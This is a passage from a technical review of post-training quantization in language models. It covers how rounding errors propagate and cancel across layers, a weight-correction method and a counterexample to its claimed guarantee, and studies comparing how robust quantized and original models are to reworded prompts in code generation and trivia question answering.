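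The error in a block's update comes partly from the rounding of the block's own weights and partly from the block's response to an input that is already wrong. The response accounts for 99.9% of the cancellation. Trained blocks therefore tend to counteract a disturbance in their input, regardless of the rounding in that block. They might also counteract some of the disturbance from a typo, which would make the model steadier at any precision. But the experiments used the same text for both models, so they don't test this.

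The final error also has a limited effect on the scores of individual tokens. The last layer scores each token by comparing the final activations with a weight vector for that token. Quantization rotated the final activations by about 12.5° on average, but changed their angle to a typical token's vector by only 0.16°. In thousands of dimensions, a rotation in a random direction moves the activations almost at right angles to any one token's vector, so the angle between them barely changes. The highest-ranked tokens had the smallest relative changes in score, although even a small change can swap the ranks of two nearly tied tokens.

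The cancellation sometimes fails. The averages leave out about 0.28% of positions, where the quantized model's activations were far from their normal size, and some of these positions produced bad outputs. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have about three such positions. Looped language models can have larger errors. *LoopQuant* (2026) reports that under conventional W4A4 quantization, the relative error in such a model rose above 1.2 in several layers, so the error was larger than the signal.

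### Correcting the error from earlier layers

Many PTQ methods for language models quantize one layer at a time. According to Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, the growth of errors across layers is a key limitation of these methods, especially at low precision. Their correction adjusts each layer's weights before rounding, to compensate for the error in the layer's input. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, writes the new target for the weights as

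W* = W + α · W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

Here X holds the layer's inputs in the original model, X̂ holds its inputs in the partly quantized one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with W = 2, X = 1 and X̂ = 0.8. With α = 1, the new target weight is 2.5. Multiplying it by the altered input, 0.8, gives 2, the same output as in the original model. With many calibration inputs, the formula finds the best compromise between them.

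Arai and Ichikawa tested the correction in 60 combinations of model, bit width and quantization method. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. By Guo's count, the correction improved perplexity in 53 cases and made it worse in seven. All seven were at two bits and had perplexities above 1,000 with or without the correction, which made those models useless. For Llama-2-7B at three bits, the correction lowered perplexity from 10.88 to 7.90 with α = 0.5, but only to 8.17 at full strength (α = 1). Arai and Ichikawa attribute the smaller improvement to overfitting.

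They also claimed a general guarantee that the correction can't increase the output error, which Guo refutes with a two-layer example. Both weights and the input equal 1, so the correct output is 1. Rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without the correction, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With full correction, the second weight's target becomes 1/1.1 = 0.909, the same rounding error lowers it to 0.809, and the output is 0.89. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.11 because the correction removes the effect of the first rounding error, which had nearly cancelled the second.

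Guo looked for this problem in two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M, using a ratio that measures how far the new error offsets the inherited one. With the rounding errors held fixed, half-strength correction does harm only if this ratio exceeds 0.75, and with ordinary rounding it never exceeded 0.07. This fits the finding for Qwen3-32B that the rounding of a block's own weights contributes almost nothing to the cancellation.

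A more common problem was that the correction didn't always work on new text. In Pythia-160M, it reduced the error of every tested layer on the calibration text, but increased the error of up to 12 of the 48 layers on other text. A correction fitted to one set of inputs could therefore fail on unusual prompts. The results for whole models were better. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a half-strength correction beat plain 4-bit rounding in every test, including those on a novel that Guo hadn't used for calibration.

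*LoaQ* notes that such corrections don't deal with the errors that residual connections carry past each layer. *OneComp* (2026) reports that the method by Arai and Ichikawa recovered much of the accuracy that Llama-3-8B lost at three and four bits, and that a version accounting for residual connections gave further gains in some settings. None of these experiments changed the prompts.

### Changed prompts in code generation

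Full-precision models are sensitive to prompt wording too. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level changes lowered the scores of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as those of openly available models. We therefore can't attribute a quantized model's failure on a reworded prompt to quantization unless we also test the original model.

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, compared how original models and their 8-bit and 4-bit versions respond to small prompt changes, using 12 code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They capitalized up to five letters, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the instructions into German and back. In one task, translation changed "given" to "specified". The original DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B then wrote a program that returned the length of a list instead of counting the lists inside it, while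 its quantized version wrote the same program for both prompts.

Their score is the original model's loss of accuracy divided by the quantized model's loss, so a value above 1 means that the quantized model was steadier. These are some of the scores on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems:

| Model | Capital letters | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
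| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.14 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.50 | Original steadier |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.78 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Quantized steadier | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| CodeGen-6B | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.67 |

(Two cells have no number because the ratio isn't meaningful if a model improves on the changed prompts.)

The quantized model was steadier in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with seven ties. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantized models are often more robust, but the evidence for this is weak. Tossing a fair coin 119 times would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Many of the comparisons also use the same models and problems, so they aren't independent.

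Models with up to 3 billion parameters usually became steadier after quantization, while those with more than 7 billion usually became less steady. The LLaMA models didn't follow this pattern on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. There, the original was steadier than the quantized version in 15 of 18 comparisons across all three sizes. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 5 could mean that the change made the original fail on five more problems and the quantized model on one more.

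Fang and colleagues write that their score accounts for differences in starting accuracy, but it compares losses in percentage points, which can favour a model that starts with lower accuracy. This probably has little effect here, because quantization lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts by an average of only 0.36 points at eight bits and 1.19 at four.

Fang and colleagues followed an earlier code-generation study by Wei and colleagues (not the group behind QDrop), which found that quantized models were about as robust as the originals. Together, the two studies make a large, general increase in sensitivity unlikely for this task at eight bits, but they can't rule out a small one.

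In a separate test, Fang and colleagues added noise to the models' weights, and the quantized models usually kept more of their accuracy. But the code added noise only to parameters that receive gradients. Quantized weights normally don't, so most of the weights in the quantized models may have received no noise.

### Changed prompts in question answering

In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of change to prompts, including typos, emojis, slang and repeated words. They applied each kind to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, once with up to 4 changes per prompt and once with up to 16. The main tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, both the originals and versions quantized to two to eight bits. On the changed prompts, five 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B were about as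 accurate as the original model.

Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization makes language models more robust to natural changes in their input. One reason they give is that 4-bit models had the highest accuracy on changed prompts for a given amount of storage. But this compares models with different parameter counts. In their measurements, Qwen3-32B at four bits and Qwen3-8B at 16 bits both take up about 15.3 GB. If the 32B model does better, it's probably because it has more parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rounding.

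The other main measure is how well a model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. When the prompts were changed, several 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B did better on this measure than the original. This is useful for deciding when to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show that the answers are steadier. A model could change many answers after a typo and still be uncertain about exactly those answers.

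The accuracy results also compare accuracy levels, not drops in accuracy, so they don't separate a general loss of quality from extra sensitivity to input changes. Separating the two would require the paired measurement described earlier, which follows the same questions through both models.

Both studies leave out long reasoning, where a changed token can affect the most later text. Ayadi and colleagues limited each answer to 20 tokens, and the programs in the coding tests are usually short. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, 98% of 20-token answers would stay identical, compared with less than 1% of 5,000-token answers. But a model also has more chances to correct a mistake in a long answer, so the final result could be more or less sensitive than these short tests suggest.
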